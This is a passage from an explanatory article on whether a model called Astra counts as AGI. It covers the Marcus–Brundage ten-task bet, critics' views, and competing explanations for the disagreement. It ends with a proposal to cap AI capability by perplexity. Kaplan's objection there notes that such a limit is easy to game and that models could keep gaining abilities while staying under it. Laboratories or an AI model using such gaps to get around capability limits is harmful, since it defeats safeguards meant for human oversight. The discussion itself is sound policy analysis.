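| | 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
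| | 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions |
| | 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
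| | 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | 10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which at face value makes sense only if he thought his chance of winning was above 10/11, or about 91%. (Both have promised to give their money to charity whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.)

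A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges may rule a task feasible even if nobody has tried it with AI, so the lack of a known success does not by itself count against Brundage. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but developers may tailor a system to some extent. The list excludes tasks that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

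Marcus and Brundage reasonably agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but the bet makes a very poor minimum standard for AGI. A system that did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would score six. To reach eight, it would still need two achievements at the level of the world's best, and nearly everyone alive would fail that test. Roytburg's article obscures how demanding the list is by presenting it as a way to make the well-educated adult standard tangible, and it includes an Oscar-calibre screenplay among the things such an adult can write.

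Forrester, which sells research to businesses, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. It argues that he helped write the Hendrycks definition and then turned the debate to the ten tasks. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks ten months before the definition and 20 months before Astra, which weakens part of this charge. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus had also forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Forrester has a stronger case if its complaint is that he chose the harder of his two standards to judge Astra.

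In his earlier article on rumours of AGI, Marcus also argues that such claims mistake increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation for intelligence itself. He is objecting to how the models work, and the ten tasks cannot test that objection. If he means it strictly, a system could do all ten and still not be intelligent in his sense.

Forrester itself concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent". In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It judged that Astra clearly builds tools, just about learns within one session, and collaborates poorly. Yet the first of its four stages requires only effective action "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could reach that stage without being autonomous or general, so the stage is much weaker than the definition.

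### Walsh, Johnson and Altman

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Anyone with access to the model can test this claim, but one such failure would show that Astra isn't AGI only if AGI is defined as matching every human ability.

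Walsh added that the ARC games measure one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not think the public evidence shows that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. She asked what "generally smarter than humans" means: which humans, at what, and with what tools. Her objection is almost entirely about words, so it applies equally to a confident denial that Astra is AGI.

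Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, but also suggested it was "sort of" here or at least close. Walsh agreed with the description but doubted the term was meaningless to OpenAI, which he thinks has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which grew out of the early AGI conferences, tried to make the argument more concrete. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), dated 10 September, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society did not choose one either, but compared the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, the Levels of AGI and the Marcus–Brundage tasks.

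Much of the evidence does not fit the tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. To pass the Lovelace test, a system must create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. The society's list also includes robots and self-driving cars, but the results it reports for Astra all come from work on a computer.

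Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores do not show where Astra is strong or weak relative to people, because the tests differ in difficulty. Its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert questions from many subjects, may be more impressive than a much higher score on office tasks.

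Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced that an internal model stronger than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then put the proof into formal language and verified it. The society also points out that the discovery is evidence about what AI can do, but only the formal proof is evidence about Astra.

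That distinction matters only under some definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", so it might allow both models to count together. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, the solution is relevant to task 9, though the judges would have to decide whether a proof is "paradigm-shifting". The formal proof is relevant to task 10, but that task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

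Some of the society's evidence is now out of date. The society reported ARC Prize's results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had saturated by mid-November. The newer results show that AI can master the test's games, but they provide little evidence about whether it meets the definitions that concern lasting memory, physical work or values.

### Why disagreement grows as systems improve

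One explanation is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. For example, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics said it had relied on brute force and did not understand chess. The same idea appears in the well-known saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The historian Pamela McCorduck called this tendency an "odd paradox", because it leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved.

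The AI effect isn't always a bias. Deep Blue's narrowness was a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. A change of standard is more suspect when the critic cannot say what is still missing or how to detect it. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Many people would call a system that matches his abilities human-level, and his claim about the spark would be easier to assess if he proposed a test for it.

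Standards for AGI are also being lowered. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the line between people and machines with every advance to keep them separate, whereas the leading laboratories are now trying to erase it. The AI effect cannot explain this lowering of standards.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has offered a different explanation. He compares AGI to a region with vague borders that matter only when you get close. Someone driving from Lisbon to the Alps doesn't need to know exactly where the Alps begin. Two passengers with different ideas about the border will agree for most of the journey that they haven't arrived, then start to argue in the foothills, though neither has changed their mind.

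The verdicts on the five cases fit this well. The chess engine fails under all seven definitions, so nobody in 1997 had to choose between them. The agents of late 2026 get one clear yes, one probable no and five verdicts that each depend on an unsettled question. A system with such uneven abilities passes some of the proposed borders years before others, which makes the foothills wider.

If the AI effect is the main cause, the same people should be raising their standards after each success, whereas if Irving is right, people should come to disagree even if they keep their standards. Several of those involved wrote down their standards well before Astra: Marcus and Brundage in December 2024, Chollet in the same month, Forrester in August 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues that October. Forrester concluded that Astra was AGI, while Marcus and ARC Prize did not, and none of them had to change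 their written standards to reach their conclusions. This favours Irving's explanation where standards were written down. It is harder to tell which explanation fits people who never wrote down a standard, or who dropped theirs as Huang did.

### A limit on a measured quantity

People who need a threshold for a practical purpose can set one without defining AGI. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise these limits over time. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the suggestion came from Pachocki.

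To calculate it, an examiner gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and their geometric mean is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Since lower is better, a limit on AI would set a minimum perplexity for models.

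Perplexity has advantages over "generally smarter than humans" as a criterion. Two examiners with the same model and text should get the same number, and no one has to decide whether the model truly understands anything. But perplexity does not measure how far a model exceeds people, so someone would still have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which abilities.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives a reason to expect trouble with that step. He argues that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree always represents the same difference in heat. A fall in perplexity from 5 to 4 might therefore mean a small gain in ability, and a fall from 4 to 3 an enormous one. A single limit could still work if lower perplexity reliably went with greater ability, because perplexity would only need to rank systems in the right order.

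Jared Kaplan of Anthropic doubts that perplexity is reliable even in that sense. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, he released Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could make a model worse at predicting sports reports without reducing its programming ability. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The model could therefore stay within the limit while its abilities kept growing.
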